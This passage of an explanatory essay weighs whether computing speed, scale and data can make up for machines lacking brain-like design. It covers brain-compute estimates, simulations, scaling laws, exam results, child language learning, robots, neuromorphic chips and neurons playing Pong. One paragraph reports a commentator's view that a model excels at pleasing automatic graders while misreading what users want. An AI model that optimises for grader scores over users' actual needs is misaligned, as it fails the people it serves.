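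Counting parts can also produce a figure that is far too high. The V100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who did not know how it worked might assume one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it would take 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. If groups of neurons work together as transistors do, an estimate based on counting synapses could be too high for the same reason.

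### Choosing a level of detail

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) ask how closely a simulation would have to copy the brain's biology. They distinguish eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop they held, most participants expected the level needed to be one of three in the middle.

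| What the simulation includes | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Neurons, their spikes and changing synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| The above, plus ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell | 10²² |
| The above, plus the concentrations of chemicals within each cell | 10²⁵ |

How much detail a simulation needs depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A laptop's behavior can be predicted from its 0s and 1s without tracking individual electrons. Turbulent fluids lack this separation because small eddies keep influencing large ones. If the brain is like the laptop, a simulation can leave out everything below a certain level. If it is like turbulence, Sandberg and Bostrom say, whole brain emulation is not feasible. Better machines might still make up the difference, since that does not require copying a brain.

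### How complicated is one neuron?

Much of the disagreement is about what a single neuron does. The next table shows figures that Carlsmith collected for four ways of modelling when a neuron fires, each multiplied by 10¹¹ neurons.

| Model of a neuron | Operations | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simple unit in many artificial networks | 1 every 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
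| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many firing patterns | 13 every 1 ms | 13,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin and Huxley's equations | 120 every 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | 10¹⁷ |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' deep network | 10 million every 1 ms | 10 billion | 10²¹ |

The last row comes from a 2020 study in which David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate one neuron from the cortex. They needed seven layers of 128 channels each to predict the neuron's spikes to the millisecond. Most of the difficulty came from one kind of receptor, NMDA. When they removed its effects, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

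The neuron they imitated was itself a detailed computer model, so the result depends on how accurate that model is. They also thought a smaller network might work. The deep network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model, which suggests that much of the biological detail can be compressed. Carlsmith adds that needing a powerful system to predict something does not make that thing equally powerful. For example, a hurricane can't do the other work of the supercomputer needed to predict it.

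Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a good test, which is to teach a real neuron a task that their network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, estimates of the computing needed to match a brain that are based on simple neurons would be much too low.

In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues reported recordings from slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. Some dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its signals, produced spikes of their own. These spikes were strongest when the input only just reached the threshold, and weakened as the input grew. In a computer model of such a cell, either of two inputs alone set off a strong dendritic spike, but both together did not. The modelled dendrite was therefore computing exclusive-or, which a single McCulloch–Pitts unit cannot do.

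This is good evidence that the simplest model leaves something out, but the missing part may not take much computing, since three simple units can also compute exclusive-or. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold-like rule, which takes about 1,010 operations. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own rule, raises the total to 1,120, or 11% more. The increase would be much larger if a simulation had to update every branch each millisecond, even when no spikes were arriving.

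In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that dendritic spikes make a single neuron comparable to a small convolutional network, a type of artificial network often used to recognise images. On that basis, he estimated about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, a million times Carlsmith's middle figure. He called this a lower bound because he had left out most of what proteins and genes do inside the cell.

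Dettmers is right that neurons contain a great deal of machinery. But some of it feeds and repairs the cell, and a simulation needs only the processes that affect the cell's signals to other cells. Dettmers also gives the average firing rate as about 200 spikes a second. According to the energy estimate that Carlsmith cites, even 13 spikes a second in the cortex would use more energy than the entire body does.

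### What simulations have achieved

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating 302 neurons with Hodgkin and Huxley's equations takes about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, which a phone can easily supply. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

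Mengdi Zhao and colleagues made some progress in 2024 by connecting detailed models of some of the worm's neurons to a simulated body in a simulated fluid. The simulated worm moved towards food in a realistic zigzag. This is one of the worm's many behaviours, and the model leaves out the neurons that are not involved in it. *BrainFuse* (2026) describes a model of the worm's sensory and motor circuit that takes a different short cut, replacing the worm's own wiring between the sensory neurons and the cells that command movement with a generic trained network.

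Fly models cover far more neurons in much less detail. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated an adult fruit fly's brain from its wiring diagram, which has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Every simulated neuron followed the same simple rule, and neurons differed only in their wiring and the type of chemical they release. When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the activity spread to neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. They then tested some of the model's predictions by activating the same neurons in living flies, and most of those predictions were correct.

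The model has no body, does not learn, and leaves out differences in how individual neurons respond, yet it predicts feeding surprisingly well. This is some of the best evidence that a simulation can omit a lot of biology. But the behaviours studied, feeding and grooming, depend on fairly direct routes from the senses to the muscles. Slower processes, such as learning where food is, may depend on what the model leaves out.

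Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) filled in some of the missing information by training a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system. They adjusted the unknown properties of its neurons until it could detect motion. Its activity then agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies, which they had not used in training.

Some publicity has greatly exaggerated these results. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) cites an article in *The Verge* headlined "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer".

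The largest simulations are of mammals. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes one of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 800 million FLOP/s per neuron. At the same rate, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would need about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and a simulation that had to run as fast as a living brain might need more. The model also covers only the cortex, which has about an eighth of a mouse's neurons.

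Another simulation, called Digital Brain, has as many neurons as a human brain and runs on 14,012 graphics processors. It has 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron, while most estimates for a real brain are between 1,000 and 10,000.

These projects have mainly tested whether supercomputers can handle models of this size. They have not shown that the models do what a mouse or a person does. Size alone proves very little, since the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses in 2005 on 27 ordinary processors. Simulating one second took 50 days. He didn't have enough memory to store the connections, so the program regenerated them each time it needed them.

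Dettmers fairly objects that such simulations can produce signals that look like a brain's without anyone knowing what they mean. He would learn more from a simulated visual system that could recognise objects in photographs.

### Chips, data centres and 20 watts

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip in wide use in 2026, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and draws about 1,000 watts, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain. The table shows how many of these chips, running at full speed, it would take to match each estimate.

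| Estimate (FLOP/s) | Chips | Power | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Carlsmith, low) | 1/200 | 5 W | a quarter |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith, middle) | 1/2 | 500 W | 25 times |
| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith, high) | 50 | 50 kW | 2,500 times |
| 10²¹ (Dettmers) | 500,000 | 500 MW | 25 million times |

A data centre with 100,000 of the chips could perform 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is enough for 200,000 brains by Carlsmith's middle estimate, but only a fifth of one by Dettmers's. The chips alone would use 100 megawatts, as much as five million brains do. The most detailed of the three levels that Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop favoured would need 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which would take five billion chips and more electricity than the world now generates.

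Whether the brain is far more efficient than a computer, as is often said, depends on which estimate in the table is used. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the chip would be more efficient than the brain. Even if a machine used 2,500 times as much power as a brain, running it could still be cheaper than hiring a person, because 50 kilowatts costs $5 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Memory is a bigger problem than arithmetic at the lower estimates. Moravec allows one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes in total. Half a B200 might do the arithmetic, but storing that much data would take more than 500. The chips would also have to move the data fast enough, which an estimate in FLOP/s doesn't measure.

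The brain's energy use may also limit how much computing it can do. Landauer's principle in physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts is enough for roughly 10²² erasures per second. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than this, though he does not regard the argument as conclusive. The limit is most convincing if the brain computes. If it does not, its energy use may be as poor a guide to the computing needed to simulate it as a planet's orbit is to the computing needed to calculate that orbit.

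### Why arithmetic is not enough

All these figures are for running the right program. Finding that program in the first place can take far more computing. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that identifies what is in a photograph. It uses about 10¹⁰ operations per photograph, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain would perform about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. The data centre with 100,000 chips could perform as many in less than an hour and a half. Nobody can use that computing to produce the abilities of a 30-year-old, because we don't know the rules by which the brain learns or how much evolution has built into it before birth.

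Copying a brain neuron by neuron would avoid much of this search. Moravec points out in his piece for Edge that good models of neurons and a wiring diagram would reduce the problem to a very large simulation. The simulation would need more computing than an efficient program, but less understanding of what the neurons do. Someone would still have to measure how strong each connection is and how each type of cell responds, which the wiring diagram does not show even for the worm. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

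## What have speed, scale and data made up for so far?

The most capable machines of 2026 are large trained networks, not copies of brains, and the engineers who built them knew little about how neurons learn. Each task at which such a network matches people supports the compensation claim.

### How a trained network differs from a brain

A language model learns by predicting text. Suppose a sentence begins "methane is a greenhouse" and the next word is "gas". The model gives "gas" a probability of 60%, "effect" 30% and all other words together 10%. The training procedure raises the score of "gas" in proportion to the shortfall, 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and lowers the score of "effect" in proportion to its probability, 0.3. To do this, backpropagation works backwards through the layers and calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training procedure then adjusts every weight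 slightly. Engineers repeat this for trillions of words.

Neurons have no known way to carry out backpropagation exactly. It needs an exact error for every connection, which it gets by sending signals back through the same weights, but axons normally carry spikes one way. As far as neuroscientists can tell, a synapse changes in response to signals that reach it, such as the activity of the two cells it joins and chemicals like dopamine. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because in 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that small networks can learn even if the errors return through random connections.

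A trained network is also easy to copy. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, which a fast connection can copy in minutes. Someone who has learned Korean can't copy that knowledge to a friend, who has to spend years learning it too. Copies of a network can also pool what they learn. During training, many processors work on different texts at once and combine their corrections to the weights, so a single network learns from all the texts.

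In a short 2012 essay, Amnon Shashua, co-founder of the driving-technology company Mobileye, estimated that signals travel five or six orders of magnitude slower in the brain than in a computer's processor. The brain makes up for this by doing a great deal in parallel. A computer can use brute force to compensate for a cruder method, as the chess computer Deep Blue did by evaluating some 200 million moves a second, far more than any grandmaster. Shashua accepted that brains need much less data, but thought this did not matter for a machine with almost unlimited memory.

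### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of temporal difference learning, turned this into a general claim about research. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that over 70 years the most effective methods in AI had been general ones that make use of more computing power. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The cost of computing falls exponentially.
2. Researchers usually plan as if the computing available to them were fixed, so they try to improve a program by building in what people know about the task.
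3. This helps at first, but such programs gain little from faster machines.
4. Search and learning keep improving as computing gets cheaper.
5. Therefore, search and learning win in the long run.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton writes that many chess researchers had hoped to capture how grandmasters understand a position, and were disappointed when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching. He describes similar histories in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

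Language models have since become the best-known case. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 of them and fitted a formula to their errors in predicting text:

error ≈ 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Ten times as much text nearly halves the last term, since 10^0.28 ≈ 1.9. That term is about 2.4 with 100 million tokens and about 0.09 with 10 trillion. Other researchers later corrected the constants, but the general pattern held. Scale brings steady improvement, and each step requires about ten times as much text as the one before.

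In his 2012 essay, Hassabis, who now runs Google DeepMind, argued that AI researchers needed to understand the brain's algorithms, such as how it forms concepts from what it perceives. Most of the progress since then has come without that understanding, which supports Sutton's view. But both neural networks and Sutton's own algorithm grew out of biology.

Language models are also a debatable example of Sutton's lesson. Their method is general, but their training text is full of human knowledge. In a 2025 interview, Sutton criticised them for imitating what people say instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. The supply of text is also limited. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, roughly 20 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. That leaves room for little more than one further tenfold increase,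 so Shashua was too quick to say that data does not constrain the computer.

### Software and driving

Writing software suits these machines, because a program can be run to check whether it works. In March 2025, the evaluation group METR estimated that the best model it had tested could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and 80% of those that take about 15 minutes.

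By November 2026, companies were reporting much larger projects. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, one Claude model coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) over eight days. They built a working prototype of an operating system, with drivers, storage, windows, a login screen and an installer. That is 8,000 agent-days, or about 22 years of work for one agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that the new models helped the company's engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

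A company chose these demonstrations, so they show what the models can do but not how often they fail. They still clearly show copying and speed making up for mistakes. If an agent got each step right 97% of the time and could not correct mistakes, it would finish a 100-step job without error only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Agents can finish much longer jobs because they can test their code, find the fault and try again.

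A driver cannot retry a junction, and machines that drive have relied more on data and extra senses. Shashua mentions a Volvo system that learned from millions of pictures to recognise pedestrians, something a teenager can do before the first driving lesson. Yet machines have become good drivers where companies use them. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared its crash rates over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same areas. They reported 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries.

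An American who drives 13,500 miles a year would need about 4,200 years to cover that distance. Every Waymo car can use the lessons from all those miles, and it has laser sensors, radar and cameras that see in all directions. But the company maps an area in detail before offering rides there, while a person can rent a car in an unfamiliar city and drive it without that preparation. Waymo's staff can also advise a car that gets stuck.

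### Expert examinations

*Humanity’s Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, January 2025) is a set of very hard questions from specialists in many subjects. The best model at the time scored 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), and the researchers thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025. The record in February 2026 was 48.4%. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it could use tools.

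Human experts score around 90% on the exam, but only in their own fields. No specialist in ancient inscriptions would also do well on the chemistry questions, so the models already outscore any one person on the whole exam. The models' first scores were very low partly because the researchers who built the exam rejected questions that models could answer at the time.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject rising scores as evidence of general intelligence. They cite recent findings that test questions leak into training data, that some tests are badly made, and that companies tune their models to do well on them. They are right that these problems can raise scores, but a newly written exam is a good check on leaks. In November 2026, a reporter gave Claude Opus 5.5 the English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's latest university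 entrance exam. It got all 74 right in less than five minutes, by its own estimate (The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026)). The free version of another tool, Perplexity, got 71 right and left two questions unanswered because it could not reliably read a chart and a graph.

The exam resembles those of earlier years, so the models had plenty of practice material, but so did the students. Landgrebe and Smith argue more convincingly that the real difficulty is open-ended environments, which no exam reproduces.

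We also can't assume that a machine that passes a hard test will manage what people find easy. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compares how people and models did on eighteen Vietnamese school exams. If both found the same exams hard, the correlation between the two rankings would be close to 1. It was 0.04 for the model Qwen3.5-27B and ranged from −0.14 to 0.22 for five commercial models. The hardest exam for the students was mathematics in 2025, on which they averaged 4.78 out of 10 and Qwen3.5-27B got full marks.

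### Tasks that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 544 simple questions. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, so that one lucky answer isn't enough for a model to do well.

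The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a family of questions, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. The same five could solve something in every family at least once, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably.

Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. This makes sense if the error comes at the start. If a model misreads which mug is steaming, longer reasoning about the mugs won't correct the count. A programming agent, by contrast, gets an error message when it makes a mistake.

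Kelly and colleagues looked for weak spots by keeping only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June 2026. Their results therefore don't measure how often models fail at everyday questions in general. The weak spots are also shrinking. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over the previous six months and invites the public to send in questions that models still get wrong.

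### The words a child hears

The largest remaining difference between brains and machines is how much data they need to learn. Recordings of American families suggest that a young child hears about 12,000 words a day from adults, which comes to 4.5 million a year and 45 million by the age of ten. Most companies no longer publish how much text they use, but Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. This is about 260,000 times as many words as the ten-year-old has heard.

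The comparison overstates the child's advantage in one respect, because Llama also learned some law, chemistry and programming, and several languages. Children also take in more than words. The computer scientist Yann LeCun points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, that adds up to about 10¹⁴ bytes, more than all of Llama's text. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and blind children learn to speak fluently without any of it. Sight may help explain how children learn about objects, but it cannot be the main reason they need so few words.

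### Whether evolution counts as training

Another reply is that evolution counts as part of the child's training. Natural selection acted on an enormous number of brains over hundreds of millions of years and preserved what worked, so a newborn does not start from random weights as a network does.

This must be partly right, but there is a limit to how much evolution can have passed on. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits, so the whole genome holds at most 750 megabytes. Llama's weights take up about a thousand times as much. The genome also has to encode the rest of the body, and it is far too small to list the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses. It can't contain any English either, since a baby born in Korea and adopted in Canada learns English as easily as the neighbours' children do.

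Evolution can supply a good starting layout, some instincts and effective rules for learning. The counterpart in a language model is the design of the network and its training procedure, which took researchers decades to find. If we count evolution as part of the child's training, we should count that research as part of the model's. The fairest comparison is between what each learner takes in after its design is fixed, and by that measure the child still needs far fewer words. Evolution probably explains this advantage, but engineers have yet to find a design that learns as much from so little.

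Since 2023, Alex Warstadt and colleagues have run a competition called BabyLM, in which entrants train language models on no more than 100 million words, about what a child has heard by early adolescence. In one test, a model must choose the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "The keys to the shed are lost" and "The keys to the shed is lost". The best entries in the first year outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. Presenting easy text first, as parents do, mostly didn't help. In the second year, the organisers found that entries that used more computation generally did better under the same word limit, so more computation can make up for some missing data.

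In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of six months and two years. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking hours. This shows that a general learning method can get some word meanings from a child's own experience, without special machinery for language. But grammar and the names of objects are a small part of what a ten-year-old knows, and no model trained on only as many words as a child encounters can hold a conversation as well as the child.

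### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

Some researchers think that more data and computing will never be enough. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method she likes. She only has to find a program that chooses human-like actions slightly more often than chance. If one of four possible actions is human-like, the program has to choose it noticeably more than 25% of the time.

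Their proof that she cannot succeed in a reasonable time relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label that is also 0 or 1. We know that either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and we have to find out which. The proof then goes:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that works.
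2. We give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and it produces a program.
3. We test that program on new strings. If it beats guessing, the labels are predictable, and if it does not, they aren't.
4. We have now solved the puzzle quickly.
5. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara has shown that no fast method can solve it, given a standard assumption about hard problems.
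6. Therefore, Dr. Ingenia has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the resources needed grow astronomically as situations become more complex. They say any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like only until someone tests it properly.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the puzzle's strings can follow almost any pattern, including a code designed to be unbreakable. A method could therefore work very well on people and fail on the strings without contradiction.

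He also shows that the proof would rule out too much. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, the same steps would prove that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average.

A problem can be easier in practice than in its hardest case, so it is a mistake to treat the hardest case as the actual one. For example, the shortest pattern connecting the soap film's pegs is hard to find in general, but it is a straight line if all the pegs are in a row. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A learning method with the right built-in tendencies can use such structure, as the networks that learned ImageNet used the structure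 of images.

Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results can't be learned from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people can hold very little in their heads and normally do such work on paper. If the data includes what they write down, learning becomes much easier. He claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour impossible to learn, not that he has proved it learnable.

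His objection seems decisive against the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues also predicted that careful tests would show machines behaving very differently from people, and this prediction has held up better. The Vietnamese exams and the coffee mugs both fit it. But the compensation claim requires only that machines do as well as people, not that they behave like them. Van Rooij and Guest published a further warning in 2026, and Radboud University quotes van Rooij's advice that psychologists should not treat AI as "a cheat code". That advice is sensible for anyone who wants to explain human thinking, however capable machines become.

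### What scale has not supplied

In *Is a Machine Realization of Truly Human-Like Intelligence Achievable?*, the psychologist James McClelland (2009), a pioneer of connectionism, asked why people were still smarter than machines. He estimated that the fastest computers of the time would need a week to simulate ten minutes of human thought. He expected faster machines to help, but thought researchers would also need a better theory of what there is to learn from the world, better algorithms, more parallel hardware, and an understanding of how upbringing, culture and education form a mind.

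Graphics chips have since supplied the parallel hardware, and algorithms have improved a great deal. Culture came as trillions of words of human writing, a form he did not describe. The theory is still largely missing, but scale has made up for much of it, because engineers can train a network to do things they cannot explain.

McClelland illustrated the problem with a story about bridge. An expert called Dave has a hand that looks easy. He notices that another expert, who has seen everyone's cards, is staying to watch, and realizes there must be a trap. McClelland doubted that a program could treat anything as a possible clue without searching through everything. Language models have narrowed this gap more than almost any other. The same network handles cards, people and gossip, and a model given a description of the room can connect the spectator with the cards.

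Models may still be bad at working out what people want. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often struggles to tell what its user is asking for. This is one commentator's judgement of one model, though he reports that most of the feedback from other users was negative too. He also finds the model very good at producing answers that automatic graders score highly. If he is right, more training against such graders could make the problem worse, because their scores are only a proxy for what the user wants.

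Making networks larger has not, by itself, enabled them to learn on the job either. If Dave plays at the same club every week, he will gradually learn which spectators stay because they are interested and which are waiting for a lift home. A language model with fixed weights can keep notes on the spectators and reread them before each game, but playing the games does not make it a better judge of people.

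## Could machines be built with what ordinary computers lack?

A model can work around its fixed weights by rereading its notes, but engineers can also try to build machines with the features that critics say computers lack. The main candidates are a body, brain-like circuits, living neurons and a metabolism. Quantum computing would belong on this list only if brains relied on quantum effects, and there is no good evidence that they do.

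### Robots with learned controllers

Dreyfus and the supporters of embodied cognition argue that intelligence depends on having a body and acting in the world. Since 2023, engineers have built robot controllers from the same kind of network that runs a chatbot. Google DeepMind's RT-2 takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces numbers instead of words. The numbers specify how far to move and turn the robot's arm and whether to close its gripper. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats a few times a second.

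The robot-control model RT-2 was trained on text and pictures from the web as well as recordings of robots at work. It succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier model trained mainly on robot recordings. When told to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur.

General knowledge therefore improves control, but there is much less evidence for the reverse. Google's PaLM-E (2023) was a language model that researchers trained further on pictures and robot tasks. This training reduced the largest version's performance at generating language by about 4%, and the smallest version's by 87%. Learning several robot tasks together did make the model better at each.

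This may not be a fair test, because robots have had so little experience. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence built a model called π0.5 that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. It learned partly from about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots, a small fraction of a young child's waking life. More experience might bring more general abilities. But the models that proved VP ≠ VNP had no body, so some very demanding abilities evidently don't need one.

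A body can also simplify control, as it does for the fielder running to catch a high ball. *From Maps to Metabolism* mentions the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer's example of a walking ant, whose legs and the ground provide much of the control needed for walking.

Bishop and Nasuto still dismiss this approach as "tin-can robotics". An engineer makes and assembles the robot's parts, so the robot has no interest in its own survival and, in their view, no real understanding. Their objection is about whether the robot has a mind, so it doesn't rule out a robot that can tidy a kitchen.

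### Chips that work more like brains

An ordinary chip keeps a neural network's weights in a separate memory and has to fetch them for each calculation. In 2014, the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz estimated that fetching a number from external memory takes more than a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of the brain, avoid much of this fetching. Intel's Loihi, for example, has 128 small cores, and each holds up to 1,024 artificial neurons and stores the weights of their connections beside them. This design addresses the objection that computers, unlike brains, store data in one place and process it in another.

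Loihi's neurons also communicate by spikes, and a connection uses very little energy when no spike arrives. Suppose 1,000 inputs each connect to 1,000 neurons. A conventional chip would normally do a million multiplications at every step. If only 2% of the inputs fire, a spiking chip does 20,000 additions. The saving disappears if most inputs are active most of the time.

In 2019, Peter Blouw and colleagues compared Loihi with other hardware at recognising a spoken keyword. Loihi used about 0.27 millijoules per recognition, a graphics card about 30 millijoules, and a small chip designed for neural networks about 1.5 millijoules. Loihi was therefore about a hundred times as efficient as the graphics card, but only five or six times as efficient as the specialised chip. Each device handled one recording at a time, which put the graphics card at a disadvantage because graphics cards are far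 more efficient when they process many at once.

In a 2021 review of results from Loihi, Intel's own researchers reported large savings for networks with loops and precisely timed spikes, but little or no benefit for standard networks, in which signals pass straight from one layer to the next. Language models are a further challenge because of their size. In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues ran one on Loihi's successor with up to three times the speed and half the energy of comparable models on a small graphics chip. But their model had 370 million weights, about a thousandth as many as the largest Llama 3.1.

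Intel's biggest system, Hala Point, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. About 75 of these systems would match the brain's 86 billion neurons in number, though not in complexity, and would use nearly 10,000 times as much power as a brain.

Other chips calculate with continuous quantities. They store each weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through a component. The current is the voltage times the conductance, so each component multiplies its input by its weight, and currents that meet on a wire add up. The chip can therefore compute a weighted sum without moving the weights. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.3 volts and conductances of 5 and 2 microsiemens, the wire carries 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 microamps.

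In 2023, IBM described a chip of this kind with 35 million such components. Its researchers used five of the chips to run most of a speech-transcription network, which made slightly more errors than the same network run in software. Analog components are noisy, and their conductances drift over time. The chip performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. Nvidia's B200, a digital chip, performs about 2 trillion at 16-bit precision and several times more at lower precision, so the IBM chip's energy advantage over the best digital chips is modest.

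### Neurons that play Pong

If intelligence depends on the chemistry of living cells, engineers can use living cells. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, describe a system called DishBrain, made by the Australian company Cortical Labs and several universities. They grew neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes, and connected the chip to a simple version of Pong, a video game in which a paddle has to intercept a ball. The game works like this:

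1. Eight electrodes stimulate one region of the culture. The choice of electrode represents the ball's height, and the rate of the pulses, between 4 and 40 a second, represents its distance from the paddle.
2. A computer measures the activity in other regions. Activity in some of them moves the paddle up, and activity in others moves it down.
3. If the paddle hits the ball, all the electrodes deliver the same brief burst.
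4. If the paddle misses, the culture receives four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball sets off again in a random direction.

The feedback is unusual because nothing is an obvious reward for a dish of neurons. Kagan and colleagues relied on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that living systems act to make what they sense more predictable. If so, the neurons should change their activity in ways that avoid the random stimulation.

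The main experiment compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen over 399 sessions. It had three controls: chips with nutrient fluid but no cells, living cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a paddle moved by random noise in a computer. Only the cultures that received information about the ball improved. By the end they had longer average rallies than all three controls, although the human cultures had started out worse than the chips without cells.

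The published statistics imply that the human cells improved by an average of about 0.9 standard deviations and the mouse cells by about 0.6. The standard deviation here measures how much the improvement varied between sessions. These are sizeable effects, but the 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures, so they were not all independent. The cells also still played poorly. The researchers counted any rally of more than three hits as long, and in the final period the human cultures had significantly more long rallies than the noise-driven paddle, but not significantly more than the other two controls.

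A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Cultures improved over time when misses brought random stimulation, but did not improve significantly when misses brought silence or when the ball bounced and play continued. This is the best evidence that the cultures were learning from the consequences of their activity and not just improving with time alone.

Most of the dispute was over the word "sentience" in the title. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter from 30 researchers, defended many scientists' hostile reaction and challenged the claim that the neurons showed intelligent and sentient behaviour. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used the word in a technical sense and had meant to play it down. Their paper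 defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The cultures may well be sentient by that definition, but it has nothing to do with whether they feel anything, which is what most readers would take the word to mean.

Tara Spires-Jones, a University of Edinburgh neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, gave a fairer summary in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study* (2022). She considered the work robust but unsurprising, and described what the neurons did as simple circuit responses.

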